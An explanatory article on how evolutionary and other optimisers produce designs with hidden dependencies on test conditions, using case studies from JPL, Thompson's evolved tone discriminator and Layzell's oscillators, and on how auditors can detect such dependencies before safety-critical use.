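# Auditing machine-optimised designs for hidden dependencies before safety-critical use

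## What a hidden dependency is and why optimisers produce them

In the early 2000s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a computer search for new designs of the NAND gate, a basic building block of digital logic. One design gave correct outputs when its inputs changed every few microseconds, but wrong outputs when the engineers simulated it with inputs that changed over seconds.

In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues reported that several of their circuits worked only while the inputs switched faster than stored charge drained away. Anyone who designs a logic gate by hand assumes that it must also work when its inputs are constant, but the tests that scored the candidate circuits did not check this. Fast switching was a *hidden dependency*, a condition that a design needs to work and that was present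 during optimisation, but that nobody stated as a requirement.

Dependence by itself is ordinary, since every circuit needs power and every engine needs air. *Polymorphic Electronics*, by Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, describes a gate that computes AND at 27 °C and OR at 125 °C. Its dependence on temperature isn't hidden, because its designers asked for it. NASA Tech Briefs, the agency's digest of its inventions, describes an AND gate evolved for 27 °C that gave a false response, which grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. That dependence is hidden unless the gate's data sheet lists 27 °C as the working temperature. Engineers can therefore deal with a hidden dependency either by removing it from the design or by finding and documenting it.

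A hidden dependency matters little in a toy circuit, but it matters in aircraft electronics and medical devices, where a failure can kill someone and the equipment must work across its whole *operating envelope*, the stated range of temperature, supply voltage, interference and other conditions.

### How an evolutionary algorithm chooses a design

The search at JPL was an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly varies candidate designs, scores them and builds the next round from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the method to horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. Similarly, a researcher who wants a walking robot can score each control program by how far the robot gets before it falls, and breed from the programs that got farthest. The formula that turns measured behaviour into a score is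 called the *fitness function*.

At JPL, each candidate was a list of transistors, with the type, size and connections of each. In the run that produced the group's best-known gate, the first candidates typically had three or four transistors, and later ones could grow to 30. A program simulated and scored every candidate, without anyone needing to know why it worked. Most runs kept 40 candidates and lasted 400 generations, or about 16,000 evaluations.

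Candidate designs can be scored on real hardware or in a simulator. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, call the first approach *intrinsic* evolution and the second *extrinsic*. The choice largely determines where hidden dependencies come from. A design that evolves on a physical chip can use any property of that chip, including those that appear in no circuit diagram, as a tone-discriminating circuit did in 1996.

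A design that evolves in a simulator can use anything in the simulator, including its mistakes. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a force too large to store rolled over to zero. A program could therefore earn a perfect score for gentle braking by applying an enormous force, which the aircraft and its pilot would have undergone in a real landing.

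Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, distinguishes simulator features that model a real interaction between the robot and its surroundings from *implementation aspects*, which exist only because the programmer had to fill a gap. In his example, a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13, but the programmer might make the simulated sensor return 7 every time. A controller that comes to rely on the constant 7 scores well in simulation and will, "more likely than not", fail on the robot.

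### The argument in symbols

Write *x* for a design and *c* for the complete set of conditions under which it runs: the temperature, the individual chip, the load on the output, the speed of the inputs, the equipment on the next bench, the way a simulator rounds its numbers. *J*(*x*, *c*) is the score that design *x* earns under conditions *c*. Testing takes place under some particular conditions, *c*₀. The optimiser looks for

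the *x* that maximises *J*(*x*, *c*₀).

Safety asks for something different. If *E* is the operating envelope and *s* is the lowest acceptable score, a safe design satisfies

*J*(*x*, *c*) ≥ *s* for every *c* in *E*.

If an envelope *E* lists only temperature and voltage, "every *c* in *E*" includes every possible state of everything else. The optimiser's formula contains only one point, *c*₀, so two designs with the same score there have the same prospects in the next round, however differently they behave elsewhere. Selection does not penalise reliance on *c*₀, and favours it wherever it raises the score even slightly. This argument does not depend on mutation or breeding, so it applies to any procedure that picks designs by measured performance, including the training of an image classifier that learns to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

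Time and expense are a large part of why designs aren't tested under more conditions, and they always create pressure to keep tests short and in one place. According to Thompson and colleagues, evaluations account for virtually all the time and expense of artificial evolution. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free movement, at 39 minutes a generation for 100 generations. Running every trial in two kinds of room would double the time.

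The formal argument shows only that selection *permits* hidden dependencies. How often they occur is an empirical question. Lehman and colleagues think they are common, because exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than doing the task. In one of their cases, researchers wanted simulated agents to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, so they reshuffled the answers every generation to prevent the agents from inheriting them. The best neural networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, and the networks just reversed their last reward. In a random order, the same rule would be right about half the time. Here *c*₀ included a strict alternation that nobody had thought of as a condition, and putting the items in random order solved the problem.

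Such anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 from 90 submissions for being surprising. The JPL group's account is more useful because it concerns ordinary practice. Looking back over their own and other people's evolved designs, Stoica and colleagues concluded that these do not normally work outside the model and the tight conditions in which they evolved. Yet the same paper reports that most, but not all, of the group's logic gates worked at supply voltages 10% above or below nominal and at temperatures from −20 to 200 °C, after only partial testing during evolution. A narrowly tested design may therefore work in other conditions, but whether it does depends on luck and the underlying physics.

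### A worked example

Suppose two designs reach the final round. Design A scores 0.95 everywhere. Design B scores 0.99 in the laboratory, where the temperature is steady, and 0.55 at other temperatures. The supply voltage does not affect Design B's score.

| What the optimiser scores | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 0.95 | 0.99 | B |
| Average of the laboratory and another temperature | 0.95 | 0.77 | A |
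| Average of the laboratory and another supply voltage | 0.95 | 0.99 | B |

On laboratory scores alone, B wins by 0.04 and looks better, and those scores don't reveal its dependence on temperature. Adding a single test at another temperature, with equal weight, lowers B's average to (0.99 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.77 and reverses the ranking. A much smaller weight would also reverse it. If a fraction *p* of the trials take place at other temperatures, B averages 0.99 − 0.44*p*, which falls below 0.95 once *p* exceeds one in eleven.

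The bottom row is troubling because B still wins with its dependency intact, even though the optimiser has varied a condition and testers can truthfully report two operating conditions. Varying conditions helps only if it includes the condition the design depends on. Jakobi's remedy for simulators has the same limit. He proposes randomly changing every implementation aspect from trial to trial, so that no controller can score reliably by relying on one, but he says the hardest part is identifying these aspects. They tend to be by-products of the modelling and are easy to miss.

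The averaging is a second weakness. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, a survey of the field, report that most work on robust designs maximises the expected score, which is the average over possible disturbances, weighted by their probability. They warn that good and bad deviations can cancel in an average, so a design with large swings can pass for a robust one. In the example, a design C that scored 1.00 under nineteen conditions and 0.20 under the twentieth would average 0.96 and beat A, despite failing badly one time in twenty. That might be acceptable for a music player, but the safety condition above must hold for every *c*, and a high average does not guarantee that.

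Jin and Branke mention treating the average and the variance as separate goals, which would at least show how much C's performance varies. They also note that quality and robustness usually trade off. In the example, A loses 0.04 of laboratory performance in exchange for its robustness, and a team that reports only its best laboratory score has a reason not to accept that loss.

### What human designers do differently

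Human engineers, like optimisers, test under limited conditions, but their products do not usually stop working when their surroundings change slightly. Much of the difference comes from how engineers arrive at a design. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson explains that to make full use of a circuit's physics, an engineer would have to consider the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon at once. Nobody can do this, so engineers break the system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at each higher level.

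Design restrictions help block hidden dependencies. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Real transistors pass through intermediate voltages as they switch, and the on/off model holds only if those voltages don't affect the result. Designers therefore commonly add a clock, which makes each part of the circuit wait until its neighbours have settled. As Thompson and colleagues put it, the designer must suppress in the hardware whatever the model leaves out. A circuit built this way cannot easily come to rely on a stray electrical effect, but the restrictions only protect against effects that their writers knew about.

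A search follows no such rules unless someone supplies them. Another of the JPL group's early circuits, an AND gate, had its inputs wired to transistor terminals that draw current from whatever drives them. The gate worked in the test, where its output fed a fixed capacitor, but the voltage degraded when its output fed a copy of itself. This is a serious defect because logic gates are meant to connect to one another. The group later added a constraint from ordinary engineering practice, allowing inputs to connect only to the terminal that draws almost no current. The constraint also cut the time needed to evolve gates that could drive one another by almost a factor of ten.

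Human designers also bring unwritten knowledge. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal specification and outperformed earlier published designs by a factor of two. But one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which any optical engineer would have known to avoid without a written rule.

Thompson saw the constraints of conventional design mainly as a drawback because they exclude most possible circuits, and he argued that evolution without them could do more with less silicon. He also said the "outstanding problem" with unconstrained evolution is that circuits can become too closely tailored to the exact conditions in which they evolved. Both the benefit and the problem arise because the search may use every physical effect available, and it will use some that are available only on the bench where the circuit evolved.

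Before certain products can be certified for use, the law requires the manufacturer to give an authority, such as an aviation or medical-device regulator, evidence that the product is safe enough. The evidence can include test results, an explanation of how the design works and a record of how it was produced. Test results from *c*₀ only repeat the score the optimiser used to choose the design, and cannot distinguish A from B. An explanation is harder to supply. Stoica and colleagues wrote that evolved circuits were notoriously hard to explain, and that it is risky to accept designs whose behaviour nobody can predict outside the test points.

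## The evolved tone discriminator of 1996

Between 1996 and 1999, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex tried to explain how an evolved circuit distinguishes a high-pitched tone from a lower one. He and a colleague worked out most of the mechanism but never identified the main physical effect it relies on. He also tested the circuit at high and low temperatures and on other silicon, so its hidden dependencies are unusually well documented.

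### The task and the search

The circuit had one output and one input, which received square waves (signals that switch between two voltages) at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). Ideally, the output would go to 5 volts as soon as one tone arrived and to 0 volts as soon as the other did. Thompson meant the task as a first step towards pattern recognition, and suggested that such a circuit might decode data sent down a telephone line.

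Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock. *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a New Scientist article (Davidson, 1997), explains that a designer would count clock ticks between the peaks of the wave and find ten times as many for the 1 kHz tone as for the 10 kHz tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work, because the capacitor takes a known time to charge through the resistor. Thompson allowed neither method. The circuit could use at most 100 logic cells, each of which responds within about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, or 200,000 times as long. Many people thought such a circuit couldn't do the job, which *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine profile of Thompson's work (Taubes, 1998), compares to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting.

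Thompson evolved the circuit in a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a Xilinx XC6216, a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) with 64 by 64 cells. An FPGA is a chip whose logic cells and wiring a user sets by loading a configuration. Each cell on this chip connects to its four neighbours. It can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and can also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Eighteen bits of memory configure each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits describes the whole corner. The evolutionary algorithm varied this string, called the *genotype*. No configuration can damage this chip, so Thompson could load any string without first checking that it made sense as a circuit.

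The search began with 50 random strings. To score one, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone. If *i*ₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of tone *t*, the fitness was proportional to

| *k*₁ × (sum of *i*ₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i*ₜ over the 10 kHz tones) |.

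A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, so either tone could be the one that produced 5 volts. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents picked with a bias towards high scorers, and random changes flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

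The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ corrected for the measuring equipment's integrator, which gave slightly different readings for the same square wave at the two frequencies. The values Thompson used imply a difference of about 0.7%. Without the correction, a circuit that connected its input directly to its output earned a small score, and the search could not improve on it. This was already a small hidden dependency on the integrator, and it was easy to catch only because a plain wire is obviously not a tone discriminator.

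The best of the first 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts regardless of its input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400, it was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that made no sense as digital signals. The polarity later reversed, which the formula permitted. The last spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations of 50 take about 14.5 days, which fits his report that the experiment lasted two to three weeks.

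The odd waveforms appeared because the evolved circuit used its gates as amplifiers wired into loops rather than as logic gates. The fitness function did not enforce the on/off rules of digital design, so the search could select such circuits regardless of the voltages they produced.

### Which cells mattered

Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output and excluded everything else. To be cautious, he assumed that every input to a cell could affect its result, even where the cell's logical function ignored that input. About half the cells and wires remained.

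He then searched for the largest set of cells that he could *clamp*, meaning fix at a constant value, without changing the circuit's behaviour. A program did most of the work:

1. Pick a cell at random and fix its output at 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Run the fitness test, for longer than during evolution so that small losses show up.
3. If the score drops, release the cell. Otherwise leave the clamp in place.
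4. Pick another cell and repeat, keeping all the clamps so far.

Keeping the earlier clamps is important because two cells may each be able to do the same job. Clamping either one alone would then change nothing, so testing cells individually would make both wrongly appear unnecessary. With one already clamped, clamping the other shows that it is necessary.

The program wrongly left certain cells in the top-left corner clamped. Clamping each one lowered the score by less than the test could detect, but the combined loss was plain. Thompson settled these cases by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes after a clamp to catch rare spikes. Any procedure that approves small changes one at a time can make this mistake, however sensitive its test.

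Thompson could hold 68 of the 100 cells constant at once, so the circuit relied on only the remaining 32. He thought there might be a reason for the small number. Under common conditions, this kind of search tends to favour circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and a mutation is less likely to harm a circuit that relies on few cells.

Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output, so the tracing step had excluded them, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson shaded these cells grey in his diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, even though no other cell used its result. He suspected that the grey cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic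 coupling. Taubes reports that Thompson also considered the silicon beneath the circuit as a possible route. An engineer who checked only the wiring diagram would have removed all of these cells as unused.

Popular accounts have confused the cell count. Davidson reported 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no connection to the output, but Thompson's 32 already includes the grey cells. Davidson's wording is probably why *On the Origin of Circuits* (Damn Interesting, 2007), a widely shared retelling, gives a total of 37. The retelling also says the chip could no longer distinguish the tones when Thompson disabled any one of the five, which was roughly true only of the cell at the bottom right.

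### Heat, cold and other silicon

During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that 10 °C range. The search had used only two frequencies, but at 31.2 °C the output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Between these limits the output flickered, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose.

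Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heating raised the frequency of the flickering band and cooling lowered it, until the band reached one of the two test tones.

| Case temperature | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | 0 V, with brief pulses to 5 V | steady 5 V |
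| About 26 to 36 °C (the range during evolution) | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |
| 43.0 °C | steady 0 V | 5 V, with brief pulses to 0 V |

The circuit's sensitivity to temperature is to be expected, because it has no clock. It can measure time only by the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

The tone discriminator tolerated a change of 5 °C either way without any error, and at the hotter and colder temperatures Thompson tried, its output was wrong only a small fraction of the time. Many retellings make the circuit sound far more fragile. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab", which is easy to read as a single temperature. According to Taubes, a change of a few degrees stopped Thompson's circuits from working. Davidson gave the 10 °C range correctly in 1997 and rightly called it a serious drawback, since conventional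 microprocessors typically work from −20 to 80 °C.

The correct version of the story is also more worrying for auditors. If the circuit had failed at the slightest change of temperature, an auditor would have noticed within a day. But it tolerated about as much variation as it had been exposed to during the search, so repeating the test in the same room on another day would have revealed no problem. The flickering band shifts with temperature even while both test tones still give perfect results, so measuring the whole frequency response at 28 °C and again at 34 °C could have exposed the dependence before the circuit failed. Conventional digital circuits give less warning, since they usually behave the same until they approach their thermal limits and then fail abruptly.

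Thompson also expected the circuit to depend on the particular piece of silicon, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He loaded the final population of 50 onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original corner, the fittest circuit again got worse, but another worked perfectly.

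Evolution could evidently adapt the design to new silicon quickly. But a manufacturer who relied on this would ship a slightly different circuit in every unit, and evidence about one unit would not automatically apply to the next. Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping to get one design that worked on all of them.

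He later tried the evolved circuit on a second, nominally identical chip, where its performance was also degraded. The common claim that it did not work at all on other chips overstates this result, though the claim is true of other evolved circuits. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, ran a similar experiment on a modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. They first loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped until the chip cooled.

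Dependence on the chip and the temperature has therefore been seen outside Thompson's laboratory, but nearly everything known about the tone discriminator itself comes from one run at Sussex. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon afterwards, and other manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret, which made similar experiments impractical for almost two decades. In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working on replicating the tone discriminator.

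### The missing timer

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published a detailed analysis of the circuit. An evolved circuit may not have parts with separate jobs to explain, so they set the more modest goal of learning enough to answer particular questions a user would care about, above all whether the circuit would keep working for a long time.

Watching the input and output in normal use mostly repeats the test that selected the circuit, so the analyst has to look inside or disturb something. Thompson and Layzell listed ways to do so:

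- **Probing and abnormal conditions:** measure internal signals, alter the inputs, change the temperature or supply voltage, or replace parts of the circuit. Probing can itself upset the circuit.
- **Mathematics:** apply standard electronics theory, if only to the parts that are simple enough.
- **Simulation:** see whether a model of the circuit behaves the same way. If it doesn't, the circuit probably relies on something that the model leaves out.
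- **Synthesis:** build the same circuit from different components.
- **Power consumption:** in most chips this rises when internal voltages change, so it reveals activity.
- **Radio emissions:** pick up rapid electrical activity with a tuned receiver.
- **Evolutionary history:** find the ancestor in which the behaviour first appeared, before later generations refined it.
- **Population diversity:** compare different circuits from the same population that all work well.

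They first treated every cell as an ordinary gate and drew a logic diagram, which they divided into three parts, A, B and C. The circuit was full of feedback loops, which ordinary digital design allows only if something controls their timing. But in many of the gates, one input could determine the output alone. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the other. Whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of such gates broke every loop in parts A and B. Both parts settled into fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the input went low again. Part C contained the only loop still intact, and it mostly served to hold the output steady.

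A square wave is high for half of each cycle, which is 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit's output changes only at the end of a high pulse and depends on how long the pulse lasted. A single short pulse switches the output high and a single long one switches it low, in both cases within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. Something must record how much time has passed, yet none of the circuit's logic signals changes during the pulse.

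Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and saw no activity during a pulse. Finally, they designed a small detector on the chip to check for spikes too brief to reach a pin, and it found none.

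Simulations with many different delays and stray capacitances never reproduced the circuit's behaviour. Neither did a version built from separate chips with similar relative delays. Both contained all the logic and roughly the right timing, so whatever measured the pulse had to be a physical property of the XC6216 that does not appear in the design.

Thompson and Layzell examined the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the pulse. The output of its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The mutations between the two circuits had changed only details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell did not use. Their logic diagrams were identical, so a reviewer comparing the diagrams would have missed the change that first made the circuit sensitive to frequency.

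The final circuit uses a refined form of this trick. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and how it starts depends on how long the pulse was. During roughly the first 100 nanoseconds, parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. It depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C. This also explains the role of the grey cells, which fine-tune the timing but are not its main source. They all lie on or directly beside those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

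Thompson and Layzell did not find out what sets part A's starting condition. They ruled out circulating spikes, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and the chip heating itself. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

### Why long-term failure still looked unlikely

Journalists had already asked what such ignorance would mean for safety. In Davidson's article, Inman Harvey, who worked with Thompson at Sussex, asked about evolved parts in engine controls or medical equipment, "Will an expert in a white coat give a guarantee?" Pierre Marchal, of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, was unconcerned, since nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both men favoured exhaustive testing, reasoning that it doesn't matter how a chip works if it works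 under all the likely combinations of inputs and conditions.

Thompson and Layzell set out to close a gap in that reasoning for this circuit. Even a simple system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, temporarily or permanently, with no outside cause. The evolutionary search could not have screened out such faults, because it tested each candidate for five seconds. A longer test can reveal only the faults that appear while it runs, and no one can test a product for ten years if it is due for release next year.

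Thompson and Layzell concluded from the logic they had worked out that such a long-term failure was highly unlikely. A circuit that goes wrong after a million cycles because of its own dynamics must retain some trace of those cycles. But every time the input goes high, the loops in parts A and B break and their gates return to the same fixed values, whatever they were doing before. A single five-second test contains more than 27,000 of these restarts, so it provides much stronger evidence about long-term behaviour than a five-second test of an ordinary feedback circuit would.

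The reset clears the logic, but the unidentified effect survives it; otherwise the circuit could not measure a pulse at all. A stray charge might therefore build up over many cycles. The circuit's correct response to single pulses, and to tones in random order, suggests that this doesn't happen, but nobody could measure the charge directly. The reset also happens only when the input goes high, so the argument from the reset does not cover a long silence. That argument also concerns only the circuit's own dynamics. A reset does not correct for thermal drift, noise or the ageing of components, which Thompson and Layzell treated as a separate threat to long-term stability.

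Thompson and Layzell understood the circuit's logic well enough to assess whether it could enter a bad state by itself, which depends mainly on that logic. They could not assess whether it would work on the next batch of chips, or after ten years of wear, because that depends on the one effect they could not identify.

One proposal for critical uses is to place a complex circuit inside a simpler error-recovery system that resets the circuit when it detects a failure. Engineers might be able to verify the simpler system formally. This approach works better the more failure modes the engineers know about. A temperature sensor that shuts the circuit off outside the range in which it evolved would easily guard against the tone discriminator's errors at 23.5 °C and 43.0 °C. A guard against the unknown timing effect is harder to design, because nobody knows what it should measure.

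## Evolved oscillators that used the laboratory around them

Thompson and Layzell could not directly probe the inside of the chip when they analysed the tone discriminator. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a board that Layzell had already built for evolving circuits that are easier to examine. Transistors or other parts plug into a grid of wires, and about 1,500 electronic switches determine which wires connect. An evolutionary algorithm sets the switches, and an engineer can then probe any wire or unplug any transistor.

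Only the insides of the switches are inaccessible. A closed switch behaves like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so it can become a working part of an evolved circuit. In an early run, the search tripled the score of a poor hand-designed gate, mainly by connecting several switches in parallel to lower their combined resistance.

### A gate that worked only with an oscilloscope attached

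Layzell began with NOT gates, which output the opposite of their input. A gate scored well if its output was much higher for 50 low inputs than for 50 high ones. One gate, which evolved from random circuits over 2,500 generations, behaved almost perfectly on an oscilloscope, which displays changing voltages. But the gate had no connection to the 0-volt supply line, so current had no visible return path and the gate should not have worked.

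The current was returning through the oscilloscope, which connects its input to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms. The gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) that the circuit worked in simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

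A routine bench test, which repeats the measurement on the same board with the usual instruments, would have missed this dependency because the tester would have attached an oscilloscope to see the output. A quick look at the wiring would have revealed it. Testing with fresh components would have been falsely reassuring, since the gate scored almost the same when Layzell plugged in other transistor boards.

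Layzell later evolved another NOT gate for the same behaviour, with ten transistors available, and it worked without the oscilloscope, so the dependency was avoidable.

### Ten transistors and no capacitors

An oscillator produces a regularly repeating signal. Conventional oscillators keep time with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and lower frequencies need a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are hard to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them externally, which increases the cost. Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors.

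His first attempts rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation, and they failed. A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages are set precisely, which almost never happens in a random circuit. Layzell therefore decided to reward any output, including noise, to give the search somewhere to start. The fitness of a candidate was

*a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|).

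Here *a* is the average amplitude (size) of the output signal, *f* is the signal's average frequency and *T* is the 25 kHz target. The equipment took 20 readings 100 microseconds apart, over 2 milliseconds in all, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. The constant *k* converts frequency into volts. The second term is largest when the frequency is on target and every reading is the same. Readings that averaged 25 kHz but ranged from 24 to 26 kHz would reduce it by about 8%.

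A candidate that oscillated at or below 60 Hz scored only *a*. Layzell chose this limit to exclude the hum of the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz. So he had anticipated that a circuit might score by picking up a stray signal, and had blocked the most obvious one.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts (mV). According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. Nobody could fully explain how they kept time. A simulated version did not oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the physical circuit. They thought the switches almost certainly played an important part.

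### Circuits that became radio receivers

Some other circuits also scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 mV whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs.

The reward for amplitude favoured amplifiers, even if they amplified only noise. The device that measured frequency responded to any signal above 10 mV, so a weak signal could also earn the second term. A stray signal that held steady for 2 milliseconds, only 50 cycles at 25 kHz, could score well even if it drifted immediately afterwards.

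A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because a larger current would drain the tiny signal the aerial collects. The circuit board's metal tracks served as the aerial. They were connected to an open switch with an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of at least 100 MΩ. The researchers confirmed the high impedance by bringing a hand close to the board, which raised the output voltage in many of the circuits that did not oscillate. The voltage stayed high while the hand was there and fell if the person touched electrical earth.

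The hand test shows that the circuits were sensitive enough to pick up radio signals, but it doesn't identify the source. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" the circuits amplified signals from the air, and they report no trial with the PCs switched off. Their explanation fits everything they observed, but it is less certain than the oscilloscope's role, which Layzell could test by unplugging it.

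Retellings tend to simplify the result. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, both describe a single circuit that turned into a radio. Bird and Layzell refer to several such circuits, and half of their runs produced real oscillators.

In this case a routine bench test revealed the problem, because the output visibly wandered over periods longer than 2 milliseconds. This was partly luck, because if a nearby machine had emitted a steady 25 kHz signal, the circuit would have looked like an excellent oscillator on the oscilloscope. Only moving the board, shielding it or switching off the machine would then have exposed the dependency.

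Although the radio failed as an oscillator, Bird and Layzell saw it as a promising result because the search had built a sensor that nobody had specified. They knew of only one similar earlier device, an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current through a metal-salt solution in which iron threads grew and dissolved, and rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, the threads formed a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

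They argued that a simulation could not produce a new sensor in this way, because its programmer must decide in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit. For an auditor, this means a circuit evolved on real hardware may have inputs that are missing from its specification and do not come through its pins.

### A soldering iron, a switching order and a change of transistors

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, so only a tiny disturbance can have reached the board.

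When the researchers reloaded the same design, it oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off, so these oscillators did not need the iron. The disturbance had apparently knocked the circuit out of its working state, and reloading restored that state. A bench test would have missed this weakness unless someone disturbed the power supply, either deliberately or, as happened here, by accident.

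Further tests showed that the circuit also depended on the order in which the computer set the board's switches. The computer sets them one after another, taking under a millisecond in total, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). When the researchers changed the order, the circuit did not oscillate, although the final pattern was identical. Bird and Layzell suspected that it needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only from the original sequence.

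A routine bench test would not reveal this dependence on switching order, because the loading software uses the same order every time. If a manufacturer copied the finished circuit with permanent wires, the copy would have no switching sequence and might not start.

The oscillators also depended on their individual transistors. When the researchers replaced these with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, even though the circuits had evolved to within 1% of their target. This dependency would show up in a second unit but not in repeated tests of the original board.

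Layzell's 1998 report explains why such swaps matter. The BC109, a common transistor, has a typical current gain of 350, but real samples range from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of a particular sample can build an amplifier around it with only two resistors, but the amplifier would fail with a different BC109. Engineers therefore use a design that works with any gain above a minimum, which takes about four times as many external components. When a search scores candidates on only one set of transistors, adding components to tolerate other gains does not improve the score.

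An evolved circuit can even come to depend on a fault. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's evolvable hardware group at the Ames Research Center, told Salon about experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Fixing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits. No test with the faulty wire in place could have revealed this dependency, which appeared only after a repair that engineers would normally consider an improvement.

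### Oscillators on programmable chips

Layzell's board was an unusual research tool, but commercial chips gave similar results. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), by Huelsbergen and colleagues at Bell Labs, describes oscillators that evolved on FPGAs. The circuits produced a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target frequency, but aliasing made their output appear to match the target closely when measured.

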